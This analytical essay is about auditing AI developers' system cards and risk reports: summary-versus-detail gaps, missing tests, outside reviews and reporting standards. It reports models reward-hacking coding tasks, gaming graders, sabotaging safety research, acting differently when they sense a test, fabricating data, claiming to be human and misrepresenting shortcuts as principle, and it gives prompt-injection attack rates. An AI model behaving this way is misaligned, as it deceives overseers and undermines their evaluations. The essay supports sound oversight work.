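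Cao and colleagues show that companies changed their vocabulary. It is reasonable to infer that the word list now predicts less, but the drop of one word in 20 suggests that the loss so far is modest. The change may also not extend to every kind of document. In Tabatabaei's sample, the share of press releases with a positive tone fell between 2006 and 2023, which would be surprising if companies were removing the listed words everywhere.

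The releases Huang and colleagues studied all predate the list's publication, so nobody could have written them to score well on it. That isn't true of recent releases, and it won't be true of system cards written after a tone measure for them is published. Developers could have a language model rewrite a draft until its score improved. One safeguard is to score each text twice, once with the public measure and once with a measure built after the text came out. If the two scores are similar for older texts, but the public measure's scores for newer texts are increasingly more favourable than the other measure's, writers are probably writing to score well on it.

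## Checking an evaluation report for managed wording

The finance studies show that writers adjust their wording to suit their interests. AI developers can have reasons to sound either reassuring or alarming, so a reader can't correct for bias just by assuming everything is worse than it looks.

### Pressures on the writer

Reassurance helps sales because companies that buy a model want to know that it won't delete their files. Investors also want to know that it won't cause an expensive scandal. A favourable sentence can reach people who never open the system card. For example, a listing for software buyers repeated Anthropic's position that misalignment risk was low.

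California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A developer can reduce its legal risk by being accurate or by being vague, because it is hard to prove that "broadly well aligned" is false. Being frank also carries legal risk, because people who sue over some harm can quote a company's own warnings to show that it knew of the danger. American companies whose risk sections were more factual were sued more often.

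A developer can also gain prestige by making its model sound dangerous. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) described Mythos Preview as "a highly advanced system" that the company had withheld from the public over safety concerns. A reader could easily take those concerns as proof of how advanced the model was. In its launch post for Opus 4.7, Anthropic also called Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had trained, so the withheld model came across as both formidable and well behaved.

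Developers are probably more tempted to exaggerate a model's dangerous skills than its bad conduct, because being able to break into a bank makes a model sound impressive, while lying about finishing its work makes it sound like a bad product. This is a guess, but a researcher could test it by measuring the tone of passages about skills and passages about conduct separately.

### Compare the summary with the details

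The simplest and most productive check is to write each sentence of the summary next to the table or passage it is based on.

In the executive summary of its May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic admits that the model is somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several settings, including against prompt injection. It adds that its safeguards close "the gap between the models in practice". The table gives the success rates of attacks on the two models with the safeguards on and the models reasoning before they act.

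| Attack | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer use, one attempt | 0.61% | 5.11% |
| Computer use, at least one success in 200 attempts | 14.3% | 57.1% |
| Web browsing, share of scenarios with a successful attack | 12.4% | 3.9% |

The safeguards did not close the gap in computer use, where the model operates a machine through its screen. Against an attacker with 200 attempts, the two models were about 43 percentage points apart both with and without the safeguards. This test has only 14 cases, so the rates are eight cases against two, and chance may explain part of the difference. But Opus 4.8 was also about eight times as vulnerable as the other model to a single attempt.

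For web browsing, the newer model did better, though the red-teamers had developed their attacks against Opus 4.7, which put it at a disadvantage. In coding, Anthropic found that the newer model did slightly worse with safeguards on. The summary sentence is therefore defensible for some uses but wrong for computer use, and a customer who wants an agent to operate a computer would need to know that.

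A summary can also be accurate but give figures only for the good news. In the key findings of the Opus 4.7 card, Anthropic wrote that the model openly mentioned that it might be in a test in fewer than 1% of transcripts from the main behavioural audit, and that rates in other evaluations were higher. According to later sections, those rates were about 9% in a test for destructive actions, compared with about 1% for three earlier models, and 21.3% in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, compared with 0% for Opus 4.6.

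The same key findings report that Opus 4.7 had the strongest alignment-related results of recent Claude models in the institute's tests. It never sabotaged safety research, even when the testers had written the first steps of the sabotage for it. But the key findings leave out the institute's warning that evaluation awareness substantially limited what anyone could conclude from these results, and that readers should treat the absence of sabotage with caution.

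### Compare the launch post with the system card

A launch post is shorter than an executive summary and closer to advertising. The reader should note which weaknesses from the card appear in it and which earlier models it uses for comparison.

The safety paragraph in Anthropic's launch post for Opus 4.7 does fairly well. It names overly detailed harm-reduction advice about controlled substances as a weakness and quotes the card's verdict with its qualification intact: "largely well-aligned and trustworthy, though not fully ideal in its behavior". It also tells customers that another model was better aligned. But it doesn't mention evaluation awareness, which had been among the most discussed subjects internally.

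Reading launch posts side by side can also reveal a missing comparison. In April, Anthropic included Mythos Preview, its best-aligned model, in the comparison. In June, it described misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5 as similar to that of Opus 4.8 and left out Mythos Preview, which had done slightly better. Anthropic had good reason to choose Opus 4.8, since it was the model most customers were using, but a reader who remembered the April post would have known to look for the Mythos Preview comparison in the card.

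### Compare this card with the last one

A risk label can stay the same while its definition changes. In April, Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons covered models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. By the time of the Opus 4.8 card, the model had to "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, but damage comparable to COVID-19's was enough. The new definition seems to require more help from the model but less damage from the weapon. Anthropic considers the change a clarification and believes its earlier arguments would still hold under the new definition. Even so, "below the threshold" means something slightly different in each card.

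Baselines can also change between reports. In the April card for Opus 4.7, the UK AI Security Institute reported that in 7% of cases, Mythos Preview continued sabotage that someone else had started. In the June card, the institute's figure for the same model was 2%, and the sevenfold increase in Mythos 5 is measured from this lower figure. The institute may have changed its tests between the two cards, so combining the April baseline with the June result to get a twofold increase would be a mistake. But the discrepancy is a reason to ask how much the comparison depends on the choice of test.

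A missing test is the hardest change to notice. It leaves no text whose tone can be measured, so neither a word count nor a language model that reads only the new card will detect it. To find it, the reader has to list every test in the old card and look for each one in the new card.

This exercise identifies several candidates in the six weeks between the Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 cards. In April, a section called "Reward hacking and training data review" included a test that gave models impossible coding tasks. *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 cheated in 45% of runs, the same rate as Opus 4.6. When instructed not to cheat, it still did so in 12.5% of runs, the lowest rate of any model compared.

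In May, the corresponding section was called "Training data review", and the table of contents had no entry for reward-hacking evaluations, April's dedicated tests of destructive actions, or April's test of how the model reasons about decision theory. A missing heading doesn't prove that Anthropic dropped a test, because the results may be under another title. Anthropic also included unflattering material in the new card, such as a section of examples in which Opus 4.8 speculated about how graders would score its work. Still, someone who had relied on the 45% figure would want to know whether it had improved.

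Sometimes the developer explains why a test is missing. Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the Opus 4.7 card that Andon Labs, which had tested earlier models, could not finish its tests before the planned release date. The Opus 4.8 card includes the firm's tests again.

### Compare stated confidence with the evidence

For each confident conclusion, the reader should ask which test could have proved it wrong. If there is no such test, the developer may still be right, but its confidence doesn't come from the evidence in the report.

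The conclusion about graders in the Opus 4.8 card is an example. In roughly 0.1% of training episodes, the model speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. Anthropic called this the "most concerning trend" in the model's training, because it might mean that Opus 4.8 cares more about appearing to succeed than about succeeding. Anthropic concluded that the trend had not led to more unwanted behaviour, but none of its evaluations specifically tested for training-gaming, where a model behaves well to score well in training. It agreed that it would ideally have reported better measurements. The executive summary lists the trend among some "concerning hints" with apparently modest effects.

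*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* applies this check to the card's main results. It praises the card as thorough and honest about its limits, but repeatedly finds reassuring conclusions that depend on comparisons or evaluations that the card's own findings put in doubt. For example, the evaluators come largely from the same family of models, so they may agree because they share assumptions. None of this is evidence that Opus 4.8 is unsafe, and the post argues only that some verdicts are more confident than the methods justify.

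Change logs sometimes record overstatements that developers corrected themselves. Three days after publishing its risk report on Mythos Preview in April, Anthropic clarified that its red-teamers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system. The test results stayed the same, but they supported a narrower conclusion.

### When a model reviewed the draft

All these checks use published text, so they can't show an outsider whether the wording matches what the developer's staff said to each other. For the Opus 4.7 card, Anthropic tried to check this by having Mythos Preview compare a near-final draft of the alignment chapter with the company's internal discussions. Anthropic gave the model access to the relevant Slack channels and asked whether the draft misrepresented anything important or left out major concerns. It also asked for a review that could be published,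 without trade secrets, details that would help someone misuse the model, or unsupported claims.

Mythos Preview called the chapter a fair summary. It found that the chapter disclosed the three concerns staff had discussed most: greater evaluation awareness, more deception when researchers suppressed that awareness, and setbacks on some kinds of misuse. It found no internal safety concern that Anthropic had left out, but it judged a few summary bullets "milder" than the detailed sections or the language researchers had used while working.

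The review doesn't identify those bullets. One is probably about the deception experiment, and *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* quotes both the detailed section and the executive summary on it. When researchers suppressed the model's internal sense of being tested, it sometimes made up data or claimed to be human, and it inserted fake vulnerabilities into code after failing to find real ones. In the detailed section, Anthropic called the results "moderately concerning" because some of the model's honesty might depend on test-like circumstances. The executive summary mentions the experiment but calls the effect "modest overall".

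The two descriptions are consistent, since a small effect can have worrying implications. The summary gives the size of the effect but leaves out its implications. This difference in emphasis is a fault, but a much less serious one than hiding the experiment would have been.

The review also noted that Anthropic had put the assessment together under time pressure, that its researchers would have liked longer to explain the results on evaluation awareness, and that there was less evidence from internal use than for some earlier models. Anthropic published these limitations and broadly agreed with them. *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* treats this as an admission that the assessment was rushed and short of evidence. That is a fair reading of the limitations, but it leaves out the review's generally favourable verdict.

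The review's value depends on the reviewer. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi points out that Anthropic asked Mythos Preview whether the draft matched the internal investigations, not whether the investigations had reached the right answer. If the staff had all overlooked a problem, the draft could match their discussions and still be wrong. thezvi also doubts that the prompt gave the model full permission to speak freely.

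In the same post, thezvi quotes an argument for such reviews from Drake Thomas of Anthropic. Outsiders can't see the confidential evidence, and a company's own judgement of a messy question may be biased without anyone lying. But the company would have to lie outright to misreport how a model answered a particular question, and people find it easier to trust that it hasn't.

Buck Shlegeris suggested testing the reviewer by giving it increasingly distorted versions of the summary and seeing when it objects. The result would affect how much weight the reviewer's approval deserves. Suppose one draft in five is misleading and the reviewer approves 95% of fair drafts. If it also approves 80% of misleading drafts, its approval lowers the chance that a draft is misleading only from 20% to about 17%. If it approves 10% of misleading drafts, the chance falls below 3%.

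Anthropic discovered one weakness of the method when it repeated the review for Opus 4.8. Mythos Preview found information about its earlier review and tended to produce a very similar one, so Anthropic had to tell it to avoid discussion of previous reviews. The new review again found the chapter broadly accurate, with no false statements, but it was more specific. The point that no evaluation tested for training-gaming came from this review. It also noted that the draft could more clearly connect reports that Opus 4.8 stopped work early and presented this as a matter of principle with evidence from its internal activity that it knew it was taking a shortcut.

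### Simula's check of the Mythos 5 card

Simula worked from outside, using published documents. It found that the June card for Mythos 5 quietly reported several setbacks "beneath a reassuring headline", and called this the clearest sign that Anthropic had presented the model as better than the evidence showed. Its article lists three setbacks: more sabotage of safety research, weaker resistance to prompt injection, and worse handling of self-harm.

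The criticism is strongest for sabotage, which the executive summary doesn't mention. The decline on self-harm wasn't hidden, since the summary reports it.

The results on prompt injection were mixed. In the executive summary, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use tests, and had the best result yet on an outside benchmark run by Gray Swan. Simula's article leaves out the Gray Swan result. A critic's summary can be selective too, so readers should check it as they would a developer's.

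Simula also found comparable setbacks in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and called the problem common to the leading developers. Its article gives no figures for this, so the claim is weaker evidence than the details about Mythos 5. Simula credits Anthropic with giving more information than OpenAI or Google about how its models compare with competitors' and about test material that had leaked into training data, but criticises it for no longer disclosing some details about such leaks.

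The article doesn't include a reply from Anthropic. After an outcry from users, the company reversed one policy that Simula criticised, under which a safeguard reduced the model's performance on some advanced AI development work without telling the user. The reversal came within about two days of the launch. According to the change log in Anthropic's card, the safeguard now sends the request to an Opus model instead. This addresses the complaint about secrecy but not the one about how the summary presented the setbacks.

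### How large a gap is suspicious

Any summary leaves things out, so a reader needs a rough idea of how much the share of adverse findings could differ between the summary and the body by chance. Suppose a report's body contains 40 findings, 12 of them adverse, and its summary lists 10, only one of them adverse. If the writer had picked the 10 at random, we would expect three to be adverse.

The chance of picking exactly k adverse findings is:

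P(k) = C(12, k) × C(28, 10 − k) / C(40, 10)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The chance that the summary includes no adverse findings is about 1.5%, and the chance that it includes exactly one is about 9.8%, so random selection would produce a summary at least this favourable about 11% of the time. A researcher who checked 28 such reports would expect to find about three such summaries by chance, so the gap in a single report is weak evidence.

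Taking severity into account can strengthen or weaken the evidence. Suppose four of the adverse findings have a severity of 1, four a severity of 2 and four a severity of 3, for a total of 24 points. A random summary would include six points on average. If the one adverse finding in the summary has a severity of 1, the chance of a total that low is about 5%. If it has a severity of 3, the chance is about 20%, because mentioning one of the worst findings tells readers more than mentioning a trivial fault.

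Pooling reports gives stronger evidence. If three reports of this kind each have one adverse finding in the summary, the total is three when we would expect nine. The chance of three or fewer is about 0.4%. The researcher has to choose the reports before looking at their summaries, since anyone who searches long enough can find three lopsided ones. If one team wrote all three, the result shows that the team consistently favours good news. It doesn't show that other developers do the same, or that anyone intends to mislead.

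Random selection is also a strange standard, because a good summary should favour the most important findings. A better comparison is to remove the names from the 40 findings, give them to several people with no stake in the model, and ask each to choose the 10 that a reader most needs. If they choose four or five adverse findings on average, the developer's choice of only one looks worse than the random calculation suggests. If they also choose only one, the developer's summary is probably fine.

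### Innocent explanations

A summary has to be short, so it may leave out some bad news. The Opus 4.8 card, for example, has more than 240 pages, and its executive summary takes up less than two. If a summary includes several small improvements but omits a serious setback, lack of space doesn't explain the omission, because a length limit should remove good news as well as bad.

A more specific explanation for brief wording is caution about misuse. Mythos Preview found that Anthropic had kept some passages in the Opus 4.7 card brief to avoid giving readers a guide to particular kinds of misuse, and considered this reasonable in the cases it reviewed. This explanation is plausible for a weakness involving weapons or hacking, but much less so for a finding that the model exaggerates how much work it has done, because nobody could use that finding to cause harm.

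Haste is also common, and Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 has a section on the integrity of evaluations under time pressure. A writer in a hurry may draft the summary from early results and never update it. Such mistakes should make the model look worse about as often as better, so a researcher with several reports can check whether the mistakes nearly always favour the developer.

Milder wording can also be more accurate. Researchers may describe a strange transcript in alarming terms when they first read it, then find an ordinary explanation. The published card would then be milder than their messages because they had learned more.

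Finally, a writer may sensibly leave a result out of the summary because they know it is an artefact of the test. In the computer-use test for Opus 4.8, switching on the safeguards appeared to raise the success rate of persistent attackers from 50.0% to 57.1%. The summary doesn't mention this increase, but Anthropic explains in a footnote that it comes from one test case, in which attackers succeeded in none of 200 attempts without the safeguards and in one of 200 with them.

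The 9% rate of evaluation awareness in the Opus 4.7 card has a similar explanation. Another model was simulating the computer in that test, and when Opus 4.7 mentioned that it might be in a test, it had usually noticed faults in the simulation first. These faults are a reason to doubt that the model would be as suspicious elsewhere, and also to doubt the test's reassuring result, a 2.5% rate of destructive actions. A developer that dismisses a bad result because of a flaw in the test should apply the same doubt to the test's other results.

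## Outside reviewers and reporting rules

Readers can find contradictions between a system card's summary and the rest of the card, but they can't tell whether either version matches the evidence the developer holds. An outside reviewer sometimes can, depending on what the developer shares, but what everyone else learns depends on what the reviewer is allowed to publish.

### What access adds

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research as very low, based partly on an internal survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) reviewed this section using some non-public material and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative answer. METR also criticised the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, which would have made it weak evidence even if the count had been right. It also said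 Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of that research alone.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" risk rating if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It accepted the rating because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Saying only that METR agrees the risk is very low would be accurate, but would leave out its opinion that Anthropic had not adequately supported the rating.

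Reviewers can also uncover facts just by asking for material. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the fourth break-in by its models while assembling files for METR. But a reviewer can't check evidence that neither side has thought to look for, or that the developer withholds without saying so.

### METR's two reviews of the August report

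METR published two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, sixteen days apart. Each covered a different section, and both accepted that the risk was low.

METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was relatively lightweight. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the data behind it. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing. METR made small changes after hearing from Anthropic and kept all its conclusions. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sums up the result as METR questioning the method while affirming that the risk was low.

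Reviewers in this position can judge whether an argument holds together and whether the evidence, as Anthropic describes it, would support the conclusion, but they have no way to check that description.

The veto matters less for this review than one might expect, because a company has no reason to block favourable reviews, and blocking critical ones doesn't in itself make the favourable ones less reliable. It does deprive readers of warnings. Suppose an honest reviewer would write 70 favourable reviews and 30 critical ones, and the company blocks 20 of the critical ones. Readers may never learn that anyone commissioned those 20 reviews, so they can't treat the silence as a bad sign. The favourable reviews become less reliable only if reviewers soften their criticism to get it published. METR's statement that its conclusions did not change during Anthropic's review addresses part of that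 worry, though METR may still have been cautious in its first draft.

The November review was METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). This time METR had a private version of the report and extensive non-public data. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, but METR could tell readers when Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. It also thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

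To reach that second judgement, METR had to know how fast and why Anthropic's models were improving, including unreleased ones. Reviewers with only the report could have written that Anthropic hadn't ruled out crossing the threshold, much as METR complained in its review of the February report, but they couldn't have compared their own measurement with Anthropic's account. The two reviews dealt with different dangers, so access can't explain every difference between them.

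### A judgement close to the threshold

The measurement appeared the same day, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's method. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models free of charge.

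METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This figure measures progress from all causes, not just the effect of AI on research. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If that share applied to the whole increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. METR called the guess substantially uncertain and thought that other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

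Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the estimate rose from about 1.7 in an earlier system card to about 1.9 once METR included newer, unreleased models. He adds that with public models alone, someone could still argue that there had been one jump with Mythos and no lasting change of pace. The published system cards could not have settled that question.

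METR's "early warning threshold" is presumably the one for automated AI research in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk. Under the July version, the threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation dramatically accelerates progress. For the acceleration to count as dramatic, Anthropic must observe or expect "double the rate of progress", compared with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and that the trend would lead to still faster progress.

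In August, Anthropic judged that it had not reached this point. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports the company's position that AI had made its research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast. A blog post on the risk report, *AI hallucinating misleading information*, points out that Anthropic showed its models' capabilities growing at an increasing rate but maintained that this growth fell short of its definition of a doubling. As rud.is noted, Anthropic kept its "low" rating for automated research less confidently than before because its best task-based tests were saturated, meaning the models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to tell them apart.

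The meaning of "twice as fast" also depends heavily on what is getting faster. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress fits two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. If computing power still only triples, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient, which is three years of normal algorithmic progress in one.

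Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, extends this reasoning. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.) Research requires computing power for experiments as well as researchers' labour. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so tripling the speed of algorithmic progress takes nine times the labour. The figures in the table could therefore all describe the same company in the same year.

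| Speed-up | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| 1.4 | Benchmark progress when METR included models from all developers |
| 1.9 | Benchmark progress at Anthropic, from all causes |
| About 2 to 3 | Algorithmic progress needed to double overall progress, in Cotra's estimate |
| About 4 to 9 | Researchers' labour needed for that, before ideas become harder to find |
| About 12 | Informal estimates by Anthropic staff of their own gain from internal models |

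Cotra concludes from METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company appears to have crossed the threshold already. The policy's wording supports this conclusion, because it requires only that Anthropic expect a doubling and that automation be a plausible explanation for it. METR's guess of 80% easily meets the second condition. An estimate of 1.9 is also very close to 2, given how uncertain it is. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

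However, 1.9 is still less than 2, and METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it did the analysis. The lower figure of 1.4 for all developers might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is a correction. It might also mean that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR compared recent progress with Anthropic's pace between March 2024 and October 2025, but the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained pace without much help from AI, which could be higher. METR's estimate is also for October, while Anthropic was judging the models it had in July, so Anthropic could have been right in August and over the threshold by November.

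If we treat METR's interval as a rough probability distribution centred on 1.9, there is about a 40% chance that the true figure is at least 2. METR's word "plausible" conveys this fairly well, but a label of "crossed" or "not crossed" would hide it. Because the evidence is so evenly balanced, the answer depends on how one reads phrases like "observe or expect" and "substantially attributable". A reader who wants to check Anthropic's judgement therefore needs those phrases and the company's reasons, and would learn little from the rating.

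The judgement also affects how much outside scrutiny Anthropic has to accept. Its policy requires a full external review when a risk report is significantly redacted and covers a model that the company concludes has crossed this threshold. Its oversight trust can also request a review at any time. Otherwise, such reviews are optional if Anthropic decides that the model is just below the threshold. Anthropic gave METR access anyway, which is to its credit, but a company that wanted less scrutiny would have a reason to read the definition narrowly.

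Within a day, the press had turned the assessment into a headline score. According to the description of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) specified that the figure was for benchmarks and added, in one sentence under its headline, that METR had no decisive evidence that AI was the cause.

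### Redaction and delay

METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table gives readers some idea of what kind of unseen material the conclusions depend on, although METR warns that some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what was removed.

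Redactions made for commercial reasons can bias the evidence that remains. The most sensitive details are probably the ones that show how AI speeds up research, so the public version may make the acceleration look weaker than it looked to METR. Mowshowitz infers this and thinks METR is implying that its case is stronger than it is allowed to publish. That could be right, but Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, which might have given reasons for the acceleration to stop. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain how to put it together. METR's conclusions deserve weight, but the hidden evidence may not be decisive.

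For full external reviews, Anthropic has committed to terms that are better for readers than those of the October review. Reviewers get a version of the risk report with only legally necessary redactions. They may not disclose confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of the company. They must also say whether the redactions in the public version are justified and whether any of them bear on a disagreement, which readers couldn't learn from the redactions themselves. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the work may have a financial interest in Anthropic.

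In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team, along with company hardware and a place to work, according to its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic compares them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish, so "external testing" in an Anthropic report can refer to quite different arrangements.

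OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

If an outside assessor's agreement covers only the monitoring of internal agents, the absence of biological weapons from its report is no evidence about whether the model poses a biological weapons risk. Assessors should therefore publish the scope of their review alongside their findings.

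Delay matters because models change quickly. METR's November review covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July and came out 113 days later, by which time Anthropic had released Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. METR's staff had been working at the company until a week before publication, so the work itself probably took most of that time. Any delay a developer requested would add to it. If a developer could hold back a critical review until after a launch, customers would choose a model without that information, even if the full review appeared later. An assessor could limit the damage by publishing the date it finished the report and any delay the company requested. Researchers who test whether a report's text predicts incidents would also need both.

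### Rules for what reports must contain

Because access is expensive and most readers will only ever have the published report, several groups have proposed rules for what a report must contain. Such a rule is useful if it makes developers include information specific to each model. A rule that developers can satisfy with a sentence that would fit any model, such as "evaluations may not capture all risks", makes reports longer but no more informative.

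*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. It draws on consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Under the standard, developers report how many questions each test had, an example question with the model's answer, how the test was graded, the exact model version and which safeguards were on. They also report the uncertainty in the result, a comparison with human performance or a reason for leaving one out, and what result would have shown that the model had or lacked the dangerous ability. For their overall conclusions, developers describe what evidence would have proved them wrong, how long staff had to interpret the results before deployment, and any notable disagreements.

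McCaslin and colleagues found that existing reports often omitted basic details about their methods. Many of the tests were private and had little documentation. Some developers had altered a published benchmark substantially without explaining the changes clearly. Drawing on earlier research, they describe two other problems. Some reports call a model better than the average human without making clear how expert those humans were. Some give results only with safeguards on, which makes a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone got around them.

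Most of STREAM's questions are hard to answer with boilerplate, because the answer is a number, an example or a condition. The question about what would have proved a conclusion wrong is probably the most valuable. Under a rule like STREAM's, Anthropic would have had to name a result that could have changed its mind about training-gaming in Opus 4.8, or admit that it had no such test, without waiting for another model to point this out. It would also have had to report how many days the rushed Opus 4.7 assessment took. STREAM covers only benchmarks for chemical and biological abilities, though McCaslin and colleagues think extending it to other areas would be relatively straightforward.

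The question about disagreements is easier to evade. A developer can decide that no disagreement was notable, and an outsider can't easily challenge this.

STREAM also has a way to handle details that are too dangerous to publish. The developer shows them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and includes that party's statement in the report. A specific statement preserves some of the information that a redaction alone would remove. For example, the third party could state that the withheld test had 40 questions, that two experts had checked the answers and that the score was near the expert level. Readers would learn a good deal from these details, which wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. They would learn much less from "We examined the withheld material and have no concerns", which could appear in any report.

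Audit cards, which Leon Staufer and colleagues proposed in 2025, deal more with the circumstances of an evaluation than with its results. They list who did the evaluation, what access and resources the evaluators had, and who checked the process. Staufer and colleagues found that most of the existing reports they examined left out important context, such as the evaluators' conflicts of interest and their level of access to the model. METR's two reviews of the August risk report show why this context matters. A news story could summarize both as "METR agrees that the risk is low", but an audit card would show that METR wrote one from the report alone, under a possible veto, and the other after weeks with internal data. METR volunteered this information at the top of each review, so a rule requiring audit cards would make more difference for evaluators who don't.

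Parts of an audit card could still become boilerplate. If every evaluator writes that it "maintained independence throughout", readers learn nothing. Specific entries, such as "three days of access" for Apollo Research's tests of GPT-6 Astra, are much harder to turn into boilerplate.

Anthropic's November advice on safety evaluations includes a reminder that "safer" means only a better score on somebody's tests. This suggests a simpler rule, which is that a launch post should name the tests. If the post for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had attributed its reassuring comparison to Anthropic's own audit and mentioned the UK AI Security Institute's separate tests, a reader would have known to look for the sevenfold increase in sabotage. A vague phrase such as "on our internal evaluations" would soon appear in every launch post and give readers no useful information.

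The Evaluation Cards paper, which proposes another format for documenting tests, warns that readers may mistake complete documentation for sound testing. For example, if OpenAI had fully documented every release test for its GPT-4o update, the result would have looked more reassuring than what it published, but would not have mentioned sycophancy.

STREAM's question about disagreements is the only item on its checklist that might have led OpenAI to report the expert testers' feeling that the model was slightly off. But OpenAI could reasonably have answered that a vague feeling is not a disagreement about a result. Under a better rule for such cases, developers would quote each concern that testers raised and no test covered, and state what they did about it. Many of these concerns would prove unfounded, but recording them before anyone knew the outcome would let researchers count the false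 alarms as well as the correct warnings.
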